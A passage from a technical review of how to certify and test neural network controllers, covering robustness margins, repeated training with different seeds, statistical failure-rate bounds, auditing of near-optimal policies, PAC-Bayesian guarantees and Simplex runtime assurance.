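A guarantee that covers all stabilising controllers also covers some that are unfit for use. The weights (1, −1.01) stabilise the plant dx/dt = x + u, but the state takes 100 seconds to fall to 37% of its starting value, and a 1% loss of actuator strength stops it from falling at all. The weights (1, −1000) also stabilise the plant, but a delay of 1.6 milliseconds makes the loop unstable.

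The Youla-REN has the same weakness. In the simulation with Doyle's plant, the trained controllers came close to the optimal controller's cost. According to Doyle's continuous-time formula, the system under that optimal controller becomes unstable if the plant's response exceeds the model's by a margin that is smaller than 0.1%. The trained controllers may tolerate more error, but the Youla-REN structure did not require them to tolerate any.

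Engineers can add a margin by accepting a smaller family. If the loop must stay stable with the actuator at 70% of its strength, w₁w₂ must be below −1.43. The largest certified rectangle around (1, −2) then shrinks to 28% of its former area. For networks near −2x, tightening the Lipschitz limit from 1 to 0.5 guarantees that every member tolerates any actuator strength above 67%. The gain limit on the Youla-REN for the cart and pole had the same purpose. Disk-margin projection also enforces a margin during training.

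Performance still needs tests, but a stability proof makes them easier to interpret. The comparison networks on Doyle's plant seemed stable for 100 seconds and then diverged, so a longer test might always have changed the result. With a Youla-REN, the engineer knows that the loop will not diverge on the design model and can use short runs to measure performance. A safety proof also does not ensure that the controller performs its task. Anisimov and colleagues state that the certified box may contain no controller that reaches the goal, and in their experiment the average reward on the old task fell from 1.00 to 0.90.

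Stability does not prevent collisions either. The cart with gains (1, 1.4) is stable, but when it starts at rest one metre from the target, it overshoots by almost 5 cm and would hit a wall 3 cm beyond the target. With gains (1, 0.2), also stable, the overshoot is 73 cm. Galimberti and colleagues note that stability is typically the only property the closed loop inherits from the free network in their structure. In their simulations with mobile robots, they used the cost function to encourage the robots to avoid obstacles and each other. The structure guaranteed that the robots' motion remained stable but not that they kept apart.

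An invariant can guarantee that collisions do not happen. In the collision benchmark of Lechner and colleagues, an intruder approaches while the controller moves its own vehicle up or down. The vehicle has no single resting point, so a Lyapunov function for stability would not describe the task. The invariant excludes every collision state, and the proof holds for all weights in the box and for unlimited time. However, the model has only three variables and piecewise-linear equations, and the box surrounds a single trained network.

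## Experiments that train the same controller many times

A proof about a family of controllers covers how every member behaves, but it doesn't show which members ordinary training produces. Researchers find this out by repeating the training with many random seeds and examining each resulting controller.

### How much the seed changes the score

When a controller is trained by reinforcement learning, the random seed alone can change the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed in several algorithms and got learning curves that did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues later found that, with five runs per task on a set of Atari games, more than half of all comparisons would show an improvement from a change that had no effect.

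Their remedy was the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports medians and interquartile ranges, using 30 seeds per method. These summaries suit comparisons of algorithms because one extreme run cannot decide the result, but they are much less suitable for a safety argument. If 20 of 100 runs produced a dangerous controller and those 20 had the lowest scores, the interquartile mean would leave out all of them.

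Scores also vary when the same trained network is tested again. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) separates this variation from the effect of retraining on a low-cost robot arm, by testing the same trained network repeatedly as well as training from several seeds. For ACT, a network trained from scratch, the differences between four seeds were no larger than chance could explain at any one training set size. A test for a consistent seed effect across all five sizes gave p = 0.03 on one group of object positions and p = 0.07 on all positions, and the researchers do not claim an effect.

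For SmolVLA, a pretrained model, networks trained with different seeds did differ, mainly in whether the arm started to move. The demonstrations began with an idle period, and randomness in training seems to have determined how strongly each network learned to copy it, a cause that an average success rate would have hidden.

### 780 navigation controllers with similar success rates

Controllers with similar scores can behave differently near an obstacle. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) examined 780 controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. Each controller receives the readings of seven laser distance sensors, spaced 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It has two layers of 16 neurons and chooses between three actions: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30°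 right. The reward rose as the robot approached the target, with a bonus for arriving and a penalty for a collision.

The researchers used three training algorithms. DDQN estimates the value of each action, Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, and PPO combines the two approaches and limits how much one update can change the controller. For each algorithm they used 52 seeds and saved the controller at five stages of training, so the 780 controllers come from only 156 training runs. Five controllers from the same run give less evidence about a new run than five from different seeds. Every controller they kept had succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes.

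The verifier Marabou then checked six properties of each controller:

- In the three collision properties, one sensor detects an obstacle within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to one side, while all the other sensors show at least 20 cm of free space. The controller must not move forward.
- In the alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, which brings it back to where it was. A controller without memory or randomness would repeat these turns forever.
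- In the left and right cycles, the robot makes 12 turns in the same direction and returns to its starting angle without having moved.

The loop properties involve several decisions in a row, which are hard to describe without a map. To solve this, the researchers made the turning angle equal to the spacing of the sensors, so that after a turn, six of the seven readings move over by one place and only one is new.

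| Algorithm | Controllers that violated a collision property | Controllers with an alternating loop | Violations among the cycle checks that finished | Cycle properties lost with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% | 21 |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% | 10 |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% | 1 |

Of the 780 controllers, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. PPO produced the two that violated none, but its controllers were more prone to alternating loops than those from Reinforce. Of the 125 cycle violations by Reinforce controllers, 120 were cycles to the right.

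D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch with real use, which helps to interpret these counts. All 260 DDQN controllers failed on collisions and on the alternating loop, so the cause is probably the algorithm, the reward or the simulation, and training with another seed would be unlikely to help. With PPO, 24 controllers passed all three collision checks and 236 did not, so chance in training could have played a larger part.

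The last column of the table counts cases where a cycle property held at one stage of a training run and failed at a later one. Longer training can therefore remove a good property while the success rate stays high. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) had already reported this effect in a similar navigation task with five seeds. The estimated share of an input region where the controller respected a safety property dropped late in training, after many successful runs, because the networks had started to take shorter paths closer to obstacles.

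The checks had a 12-hour time limit, and 9.6% of them reached it. These were all checks of the 12-step cycles, about 29% of which timed out. For DDQN, just over half of the cycle checks timed out, so its figure of 44.8% covers only the easier half. Some violations may have gone undetected because of the timeouts, but none of the reported violations were caused by them.

The two surviving controllers were not equally useful. The researchers searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each controller would still move forward. For one controller, it was slightly over 0.42 metres. The other never moved forward when such an obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres, so it might not reach a target near a wall. The proofs hold regardless of how many candidates the engineer rejected first, whereas the best test score among many candidates overstates how well that controller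 performs.

The researchers also looked for collision violations with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and changes it step by step to push the controller toward the wrong action. The attack found 1,421 of the verifier's 2,126 violations. It found 671 of 761 for Reinforce but only 405 of 765 for DDQN, so an engineer who relied on it would have thought DDQN much safer than Reinforce, even though the verifier found almost the same number of violations for both.

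### What a violation says about failures in use

Controllers can have a 96% success rate even when almost all of them contain a violation, because a single combination of sensor readings that leads to a bad action is enough to fail the verifier's check. For example, a controller that makes 100 decisions per trip and encounters such a combination once in 10,000 decisions would fail on about 1% of its trips, which still meets a 96% success requirement.

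The number of violations is therefore not an accident rate. Even the size of the dangerous region would not give one, because some readings occur much more often than others. Corsi and colleagues say that their own safety measure is likewise not the probability of a violation in normal operation. Estimating that probability requires test runs that resemble real use.

Two choices in the study also affect what the counts mean. Reinforce and PPO normally train controllers that pick actions at random, with learned probabilities, but the researchers had the controllers always take the most probable action. A violation therefore shows only that the original random version may take the bad action. The researchers also counted a collision violation only if moving forward beat the other actions by a margin larger than the gap between the best two actions in three quarters of sampled decisions. Without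 this requirement, the count could have been higher but not lower, and the two surviving controllers may still have violations by smaller margins.

Amir and colleagues ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that those the verifier had flagged behaved badly. The bad inputs can therefore occur on a real robot, but the experiment does not show how often they do. Some of the loops may be easy to break. In one simulated example, the robot kept turning right and left until the researchers placed an obstacle 30° to its left. This changed the robot's sensor reading, and it left the loop and reached the target.

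### One hundred taxi controllers

Six properties describe only part of what a controller does. In their December 2025 taxi study, Gross and colleagues compared complete behaviour. They used the model checker Storm to compute an optimal controller's action in every state of the model for a shift of five jobs, and used the resulting list as training data.

To compare the trained networks, a program builds a Markov chain for each one. It starts at the initial state, looks up the network's action, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. The finished chain contains every state the taxi can reach under that network and the probability of each move. Two networks behave identically in the task if their chains are the same. Because the program does not rely on sampled test runs, two different controllers cannot look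 alike by chance.

The 82 networks that always finished five jobs formed one group, but the other 18 split into nine groups. Some of the 18 never finished, and others finished only sometimes.

The method works because the taxi's model has only 72,064 states. A physical plant has continuous positions and speeds. Dividing six such quantities into 100 steps each would give a trillion states, and the result would still be an approximation.

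The researchers then ranked the inputs to each of the 82 networks by how strongly they influenced its output. Fuel level ranked second in some networks and third in others, although all of them drove in the same way. The researchers then tested five networks with different rankings on the longer shifts. The table compares the average result of the five with the results of two ways of combining them.

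| Jobs in the shift | Average of the five networks | Majority vote | Best choice among the five networks' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 42.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4.6% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At seven jobs, the five networks ranged from certain failure to certain success, probably in part because the number of completed jobs is an input to the network. The training list ended with the fifth job, so a longer shift produces inputs that none of the networks were trained on. The experiment does not show that the ranking of the inputs predicts which network will fail, and five networks are too few to estimate how many of the other 77 would have succeeded.

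An engineer who had only the five-job results would have had no reason to prefer any of the five controllers, so the fair comparison for the vote is their average performance. The vote does much better than that average at six and seven jobs, but worse at eight.

The last column of the table needs more caution. It shows what happens when the model checker can choose, in each state, any action that at least one of the five networks would take, so it does not describe a working controller. The model checker found choices that always complete ten jobs, which means the five networks together still provided enough good actions, but finding them took a full analysis of the longer task. Limiting the choices to the networks' actions reduced the number of states in that analysis from 72,064 to 6,209.

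### Agreement as a selection test

The taxi networks' agreement on five jobs did not predict how they would behave on longer shifts. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) instead measure agreement in the new conditions. They assume that good controllers behave similarly, while bad ones fail in different ways.

The method needs only a range for each input under the new conditions, not the correct answers. For every pair of networks, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs within those ranges. For example, the linear controllers u = −2x and u = −2.5x differ by at most 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, but by up to 2.5 for x between −5 and 5. Each network's score is the average of these largest differences between it and the other networks. The researchers remove the quarter of the networks with the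 highest scores, recalculate the scores, and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

The experiments used three control tasks, each with 16 networks that had all done well in the training conditions. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole, and the new conditions had a much longer platform. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the new goal was higher up. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and the new conditions had severe congestion.

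| Task | Networks that did well in the new conditions | Networks selected | Selected networks that did well | Probability of this result by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 5 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 of 16 | 3 | 3 | 6.3% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The Mountain Car result alone is weak evidence, since random selection would produce it almost one time in five. Random selection would be much less likely to succeed in all three tasks.

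The method takes computing time and discards some good controllers. Cartpole alone took 48,000 verifier queries, and the selection removed two of the five good Cartpole networks and seven of the twelve good Mountain Car networks. An engineer can accept this when training takes little computing time. A more serious problem is that the method can only choose among the networks it is given. If it had started from the 260 DDQN controllers for the Turtlebot, every choice would have had an alternating loop. If most of the networks learn the same mistake, the method may even remove the few that avoided it. Agreement is a reasonable way to choose which controllers to examine further, but it does not replace a proof or a test of the chosen controller.

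### Nobody seems to have measured margins across seeds

These experiments counted collisions, loops and completed tasks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report gain, phase, delay or disk margins for a neural controller across repeated training runs, although several come close.

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) describes training a very small controller 30 times. The test starts each trained controller from 100,000 random states and counts how many runs diverge within 200 steps. This measures stability on the nominal plant, but a controller could pass and still fail after a small added delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) reports a robustness figure of 0.7917 for a benchmark but does not treat it as a certified margin of the trained network, because the formula for the figure requires a verified margin for a specific linear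 controller.

Results in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (Kawachi, 2025) suggest that margins could vary. Kawachi trained two networks to balance a two-wheeled robot and penalised one of them for local gains that differed from values known to work on the hardware. Their final training losses were nearly identical, but the local gain for angular velocity stayed below 2 in the penalised network and ranged from about 1 to 4 in the other. The real robot tolerated at most 2 to 3. Both networks kept the robot upright, but it visibly oscillated under the one trained without the penalty. Because the training methods differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed, though Kawachi notes that some sensitivity to it remains.

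Older work found that even stability can vary between networks that score well. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021), Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang trained sets of networks to imitate the optimal controller of an unstable, high-dimensional plant. A "surprisingly large fraction" of the networks failed to stabilise the plant despite good test accuracy. One followed the optimal motion closely for about 15 time units before diverging.

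To fix this, they added the network to a linear-quadratic regulator and subtracted the network's own output at the target, which makes the target a resting point whatever the weights are. The network's slope at the target still changes the regulator's gain, but usually only a little, and the regulator's large margins can normally tolerate the change.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, came closest to the missing study. They trained networks of different sizes to fly a simulated quadcopter and compared their delay margins at the hovering point. They computed each margin from a linear approximation of the plant and the network at that point. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −Kx, the delay margin is

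arccos(1/K)/√(K² − 1),

which gives 0.60 seconds for K = 2. Izzo and colleagues remark that repeated training can give different weights and so change the properties of the closed loop, but their comparison was between network designs, not seeds.

The cart with two gains shows how much margins can vary among controllers with similar scores. The table gives the range of margins over all pairs of gains whose cost, ∫(x² + u²)dt, is within 10% of the optimum when the cart starts at rest one metre from the target.

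| Margin | Smallest | At the optimum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk margin | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| Phase margin | 45° | 65.5° | 81° |
| Delay margin | 0.43 s | 0.74 s | 1.01 s |

The delay margins differ by a factor of more than two, but even the worst of these controllers is reasonably robust. A linear controller with two gains has few ways to score well and still be fragile. A neural network has many more, and only an experiment can show whether ordinary training produces such fragile controllers.

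The rod on a cart from Junnarkar and colleagues' experiment would be a good plant, because the tools for both proofs and simulations already exist. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Fix the plant, reward, network and length of training, and write down the score that counts as acceptable. Train with 100 seeds and keep every result, including the failures.
2. Linearise each acceptable controller at several operating points and compute its gain, phase, delay and disk margins for small motions.
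3. Simulate each loop with more gain, less gain and more delay, from both small and large starting deviations. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* recommends the delay test because it works on any control loop, and suggests a minimum delay margin of around 10% of the rise time, the time the plant takes to respond to a new target.
4. Search for the largest disk margin that a matrix certificate can prove. At two seconds per attempt, which is what the pendulum needed, ten attempts for each of 100 controllers would take about half an hour.
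5. Repeat the simulations with new starting states, to see how much of the variation comes from the measurement.
6. Train another 100 controllers with the disk margin enforced after every update, as Junnarkar and colleagues did, and compare the two groups.

The results should include the margins of every controller and a plot of margin against score, since an average would hide the fragile ones. A few controllers from each end of the range should then run on a real cart with extra delay and reduced motor strength.

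If the margins are similar, one controller's margin is useful evidence about the margin of the next controller trained by the same process. If they vary widely but rise with the score, a stricter performance threshold would remove most of the fragile controllers. If they vary widely and are only weakly related to the score, engineers will have to measure the margins of every controller they train or enforce them during training.

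## What testing can establish about a controller or a training process

Good test results can support the claim that one parameter set rarely fails, or the claim that a training process rarely produces a bad parameter set. The tests look similar, but the first claim requires testing in many scenarios, while the second requires testing the results of many training runs.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

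If a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the controller's failure rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 59 failure-free trials, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The 95% confidence means that a controller that fails in more than 5% of trials would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the controller is at least 95% reliable.

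The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to tests in which some trials fail. For k failures, the 90% bound is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 10%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

| Failures | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
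| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A success percentage means little without the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of a robot controller that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could be as high as 38%. With 150 successes in 180 trials, the success percentage would be the same, but the failure rate could be only as high as 22%.

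GS and colleagues designed their method for a buyer who receives a controller as a sealed program. They count a trial as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. On a simulated walking robot, one controller missed its goal in 1.5% of 10,000 trials but exceeded the safety limit in 99.8%. Only two of the 12 controllers in the study passed the 5% test without added noise.

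One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of trials but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was too high, at 5.1%. The researchers tested each controller under nine noise settings and wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds held, so they gave each bound a ninth of the 10% error allowance (the Bonferroni correction). Without this correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

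### What the bound takes for granted

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. On another simulated robot, the best controller failed in 2.9% of trials without noise and in 3.0% with strong actuator noise. With sensor noise scaled to 5% of each measurement's range, it failed in 39%.

The trials also have to be independent. In a simulator, engineers can reset everything and draw a new starting state each time, as GS and colleagues did. This is harder on real hardware, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared setups, operators or continuous operation may make robot trials correlated. For example, 59 trials after a single sensor calibration give no more evidence about calibration errors than one trial would.

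The engineer must also fix the number of trials in advance. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding trials only while a pass still looks possible, but *Physical AI* points out that bounds of this kind do not allow optional stopping. Suppose an engineer checks the results after 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials and stops as soon as they meet the requirements in the table above. A controller that fails just over 5% of the time would have about a 20% chance of passing at one of these checks, twice the intended 10%. Limiting that chance to 2.5% at each of the four checks keeps the total within 10%, but the first check then needs 72 failure-free trials instead of 45.

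Real trials are expensive, so *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to compute valid confidence intervals from a few real trials and many simulated ones. The intervals are for the average performance of one fixed controller.

### Training runs and scenarios

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes training seeds from test seeds. Test seeds set the starting conditions of each test, so changing them only gives new scenarios for the same network.

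Testing one network in more scenarios provides little information about other networks from the same training process. If one training run in ten produces a network that fails half its trials, and the others produce networks that never fail, the average failure rate is 5%. An engineer who trains ten networks and tests each in 1,000 scenarios has a 35% chance of seeing no failures in all 10,000 trials, because none of the ten networks is bad. Treating these trials as independent samples of the training process would then give an upper bound of 0.03% on the average failure rate, which is actually more than 150 times higher.

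With R training runs and T scenarios per network, the variance of the measured failure rate is

σ²/R + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(RT),

where μ is the average failure rate and σ² is its variance between networks. Adding scenarios reduces only the second term. The table applies the formula to the same example, always with 10,000 trials.

| Training runs | Scenarios per network | Standard deviation of the measured rate |
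|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 |

Training a network usually takes more computation than running a simulated trial, so the approach in the last row is rarely practical. With that approach, the engineer also can't tell whether a few networks are very bad or many are slightly bad.

To show that a training process rarely produces bad networks, the engineer has to test many networks from it. If only one network is trained and it is good, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of bad runs is still 95%, however many scenarios the network passed. Ten good networks with no bad ones lower the bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. In the taxi study by Gross and colleagues, 18 of 100 networks were unreliable, so the 95% upper bound for that training process is about 26%. GS and colleagues used one training seed for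 each combination of algorithm and robot, so their 10,000 trials per setting support claims only about the parameter sets they tested.

Tests of individual networks, though imperfect, can be combined to limit how often a training process could be producing bad ones. If 59 networks from separate runs each pass 59 trials, the chance that a new network would fail the same test is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The test has at least a 95% chance of catching a network that fails more than 5% of trials, so, with the same confidence, at most 5.2% of runs produce such a network. This takes 3,481 trials without a failure, and the result holds only while the data, reward and training settings stay the same. The engineer also has to count runs that crashed or looked unpromising, unless the process always discards them by a fixed rule.

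### Choosing the best of many controllers

Amir and colleagues had 780 navigation controllers to choose from. If each had a 1% chance of failing any given trial, about 285 would pass 100 trials without a failure, despite being no better than the other 495.

Choosing a controller by its test results can also make the confidence bound wrong. If every controller failed in 5% of trials, four or five of the 780 would pass all 100. An engineer who picked one of these and applied the formula for a single controller would claim a failure rate below 3%.

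The simplest remedy is to test the chosen controller again on new scenarios. For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, 59 new trials without a failure are enough, regardless of how many candidates there were. If the engineer uses the original scores instead, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 780, and the chosen controller then needs 189 failure-free trials. An engineer who keeps trying candidates on the new scenarios until one passes is again selecting by score, so 59 failure-free trials no longer give 95% confidence.

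### Differences that a tester can hardly find

The bounds so far concern how often a controller fails. An engineer may instead want to know which of many equally good controllers a supplier has delivered, including how it behaves in rare situations. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies an auditor who can choose any state and check what the controller would do there.

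In the hidden-branch example, the system starts at one point and moves at random onto one of M branches. Every action earns the same reward, so all controllers are equally good. Controller i takes an unusual action on branch i and the usual action everywhere else. The auditor knows all this but not the value of i.

Each query about a new branch reveals the controller only if it happens to be the right branch. After n queries, the auditor has found that branch with probability n/M. Otherwise M − n candidates remain, and a guess is right with probability 1/(M − n). The total is

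n/M + ((M − n)/M) × 1/(M − n) = (n + 1)/M.

With 1,000 controllers and 99 queries, the auditor therefore succeeds at most 10% of the time. With 1,024 controllers, a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to M, the number of controllers. "Exponentially" in the title means exponentially in log₂ M, the researchers' measure of how many distinguishable behaviours the good controllers have.

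The result depends on all but a few controllers giving the same answer in every state. If at most b controllers can give an unusual answer in any one state, the limit becomes (nb + 1)/M, so a large b makes the audit easy.

A large set of acceptable controllers is not necessarily hard to audit. Shihab and colleagues show this with a robot that takes a shortest path across an 8-by-8 grid. There are 3,432 such paths, but an auditor needs only 14 queries to identify the one the robot takes. The auditor asks for the first move, follows it to the next square, and repeats this until the goal. Half the paths start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out half the candidates.

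Training can also reduce the number of candidate controllers. A strong enough penalty for behaving differently from a trusted reference provably leaves only controllers close to that reference. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 shortest paths, a penalty weight of 0.02 left 16 paths, 0.05 left two, and 0.10 left only the reference. The method needs a reference already known to be safe.

The hidden-branch example is in some respects pessimistic for a physical plant. If all 1,000 branches are equally common, the unusual action occurs in only one trip in 1,000, and about 3,000 failure-free trips would show that it is roughly that rare. The engineer may then accept the risk without knowing which branch causes it. That evidence would not be enough if a single occurrence could destroy the aircraft, or if the rare branch became common in service. The actions in the example also have no effect on the motion,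 whereas an unusual action in a real plant would often cause a visible deviation.

### The benchmarks with trained controllers

Many controllers add randomness to their actions, so an auditor sees only samples of their behaviour. Shihab and colleagues analyse a case in which one of M candidate states may trigger abnormal behaviour. If each sample from that state carries information β for telling abnormal from normal behaviour, the auditor needs at least on the order of M/β samples. When the abnormal action differs only slightly from the normal one, halving the difference cuts β to a quarter and makes the search about four times as long.

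To get numbers for this law, they trained one controller to walk a simulated robot through a maze and another to play a simple version of the video game Breakout, with five seeds each. They measured how random the controllers' actions were, listed candidate trigger states and then imposed an abnormal action at one of them. In the maze, the random variation in the actions had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

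| Task | Candidate states | Imposed change | M/β | Samples for a cautious search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 160 | action shifted by 0.1 | 8,000 | 203,007 |
| Maze | 160 | action shifted by 0.5 | 320 | 8,121 |
| Breakout | 10,000 | best action swapped for a worse one | 2,773 | 127,688 |

The values of M/β show how the difficulty scales, but they can't be used as test budgets. In Breakout, 2,773 samples could cover at most 28% of the 10,000 screens. An auditor would have to check about 6,700 screens to keep the sum of the false-alarm and missed-trigger rates below one third, even if one look at the right screen always revealed the trigger.

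The researchers inserted the hidden triggers, so the benchmarks also do not show that ordinary training creates them. They describe these results as applications of the law to measured quantities, not as proof that such tasks are hard to audit in general.

### What access to the weights adds

Shihab and colleagues' limits apply to an auditor who can only query a controller's actions, one state at a time. An engineer who has the weights can also bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply its output changes between states. If the controller's deviation from a trusted reference can only change gradually, a large deviation must also affect nearby states. Suppose that deviation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. If one state variable ranges from −5 to 5, 25 evenly spaced queries will reveal any deviation of 0.5 or more, because no state is more than 0.2 from a query.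 With four state variables, the same spacing takes about 390,000 queries, which is easy in software but impossible in flight.

A verifier can establish more than testing because one call covers every state in a region. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines a verifier with a probabilistic model of two aircraft that may collide. The controller instructs its own aircraft to climb, descend or do nothing, based on the relative altitude, both vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous instruction, which replace a lookup table 1,000 times as large. A near collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

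The method works as follows:

1. A program divides the possible states into cells, and the verifier finds every instruction that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. The program gives each cell that overlaps a near collision a probability of one.
3. For every other cell, it uses the model's probabilities to calculate the risk from the cells that could follow. It always assumes the worst instruction the verifier found and the worst state the aircraft could reach.
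4. It splits cells where these worst-case assumptions matter most and repeats the calculation.

The splitting is essential. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at a fixed speed, the first 340,000 cells gave an uninformative bound of 1. The bound fell to 0.37 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.027 with 12 million.

For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near collision is below 4.73% when both aircraft start in level flight 40 seconds before they become horizontally close, and below 6.05% over all states at 40 seconds. These bounds are high partly because the model assumes that, after an instruction, the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The bounds were close to the estimates from 1,000 simulations in the cases the researchers compared.

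Simulation can give a stronger result for a single starting state. A thousand runs from that state without a near collision would put the risk below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But testing 100 values of each of the four continuous inputs would require 100 million starting states and still miss the states between them. The proof covers all of these states without relying on statistical confidence. It also led the researchers to an error in how they had generated the controller.

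The guarantee still depends on the model of how pilots and aircraft respond, which the calculation cannot check. It also applies only to one set of nine networks. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method would not suit a controller that takes camera images as input.

### Bounds from the training data

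Retraining creates another problem when data are scarce: a controller may do well on the disturbances in its training data and badly on new ones. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, bound this loss without a separate test set. They choose a probability distribution P over controllers before seeing the data, use the data to form a second distribution Q that favours low cost, and draw one controller θ from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

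true cost ≤ training cost + (1/λ) ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + (1/λ) ln(1/δ) + λC²/(8S).

S is the number of recorded disturbance sequences, C is the highest possible cost, and λ is a constant fixed in advance. The probability is over the joint draw of the data and the controller. The bound is therefore a claim about the training process, but it also gives a number for the one controller that process returns.

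With the recommended λ, 32 sequences, 90% confidence and costs between 0 and 1, the last two terms add up to 0.19. The term with Q and P accounts for learning from the same data. If the data made the chosen controller 1,000 times as probable as before, this term would add 0.28. For a network with 900 weights, halving the plausible range of every weight would add about 26, far more than the maximum cost of 1.

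When Boroujeni and colleagues applied their method directly to a network of this size, the bounds were above 1, and so useless, with up to 128 sequences. They then used part of the data to learn a better P and the rest to compute the bound, which brought every bound below 1, even with four sequences.

In the experiment, two simulated robots passed through a narrow gap. Ordinary training on 32 sequences gave controllers that collided in 5.3% of new trials, with a 95% interval of ±6.2 percentage points over five seeds. The simplest version of the new method reduced this to 0.90% ± 0.02. The narrower interval suggests that the method also made the result depend less on the seed, although a second network type varied little between seeds even with ordinary training. The bound applies to average cost, not collisions. The robots' stability comes from a controller structure like the Youla-REN, so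 it holds for every draw.

These guarantees have conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The plant model must be known, and the controller must be drawn at random from Q, which the researchers could only approximate for their larger networks. The cost also needs an upper limit. Boroujeni and colleagues impose one with a tanh curve, so a cost of three times the reference value becomes 0.995 and a cost of 300 times becomes practically 1. The average then hardly distinguishes a poor run from a catastrophic one. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) criticises such caps for this loss of sensitivity, but its own guarantee concerns the average over a distribution of controllers, which can hide a few bad ones. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) gives a bound that does not require knowing the plant's equations, but the bound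 covers only linear plants and a finite list of controllers.

Reserving 32 sequences for a separate test gives the same allowance of 0.19 without the term for Q and P. The test works with any training method but certifies only the controller tested.

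## Backup controllers and flight trials

Engineers can avoid much of the testing after each retraining by adding a simpler backup controller that takes over before the network does harm. They then have to prove that the takeover works, but the proof doesn't involve the network's weights.

### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a switch connects one of two controllers to the plant. The primary controller is designed for performance and can be an unverified neural network. The backup controller only has to keep the plant safe, so it can be as simple as full braking.

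Engineers then work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits forever. Some states outside this set are still within the limits. For example, a car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

A runtime monitor repeats these steps throughout the operation:

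1. It measures the plant's state and reads the network's command.
2. It uses a model of the plant to predict the state one time step later under that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, it passes the command to the plant.
4. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead.

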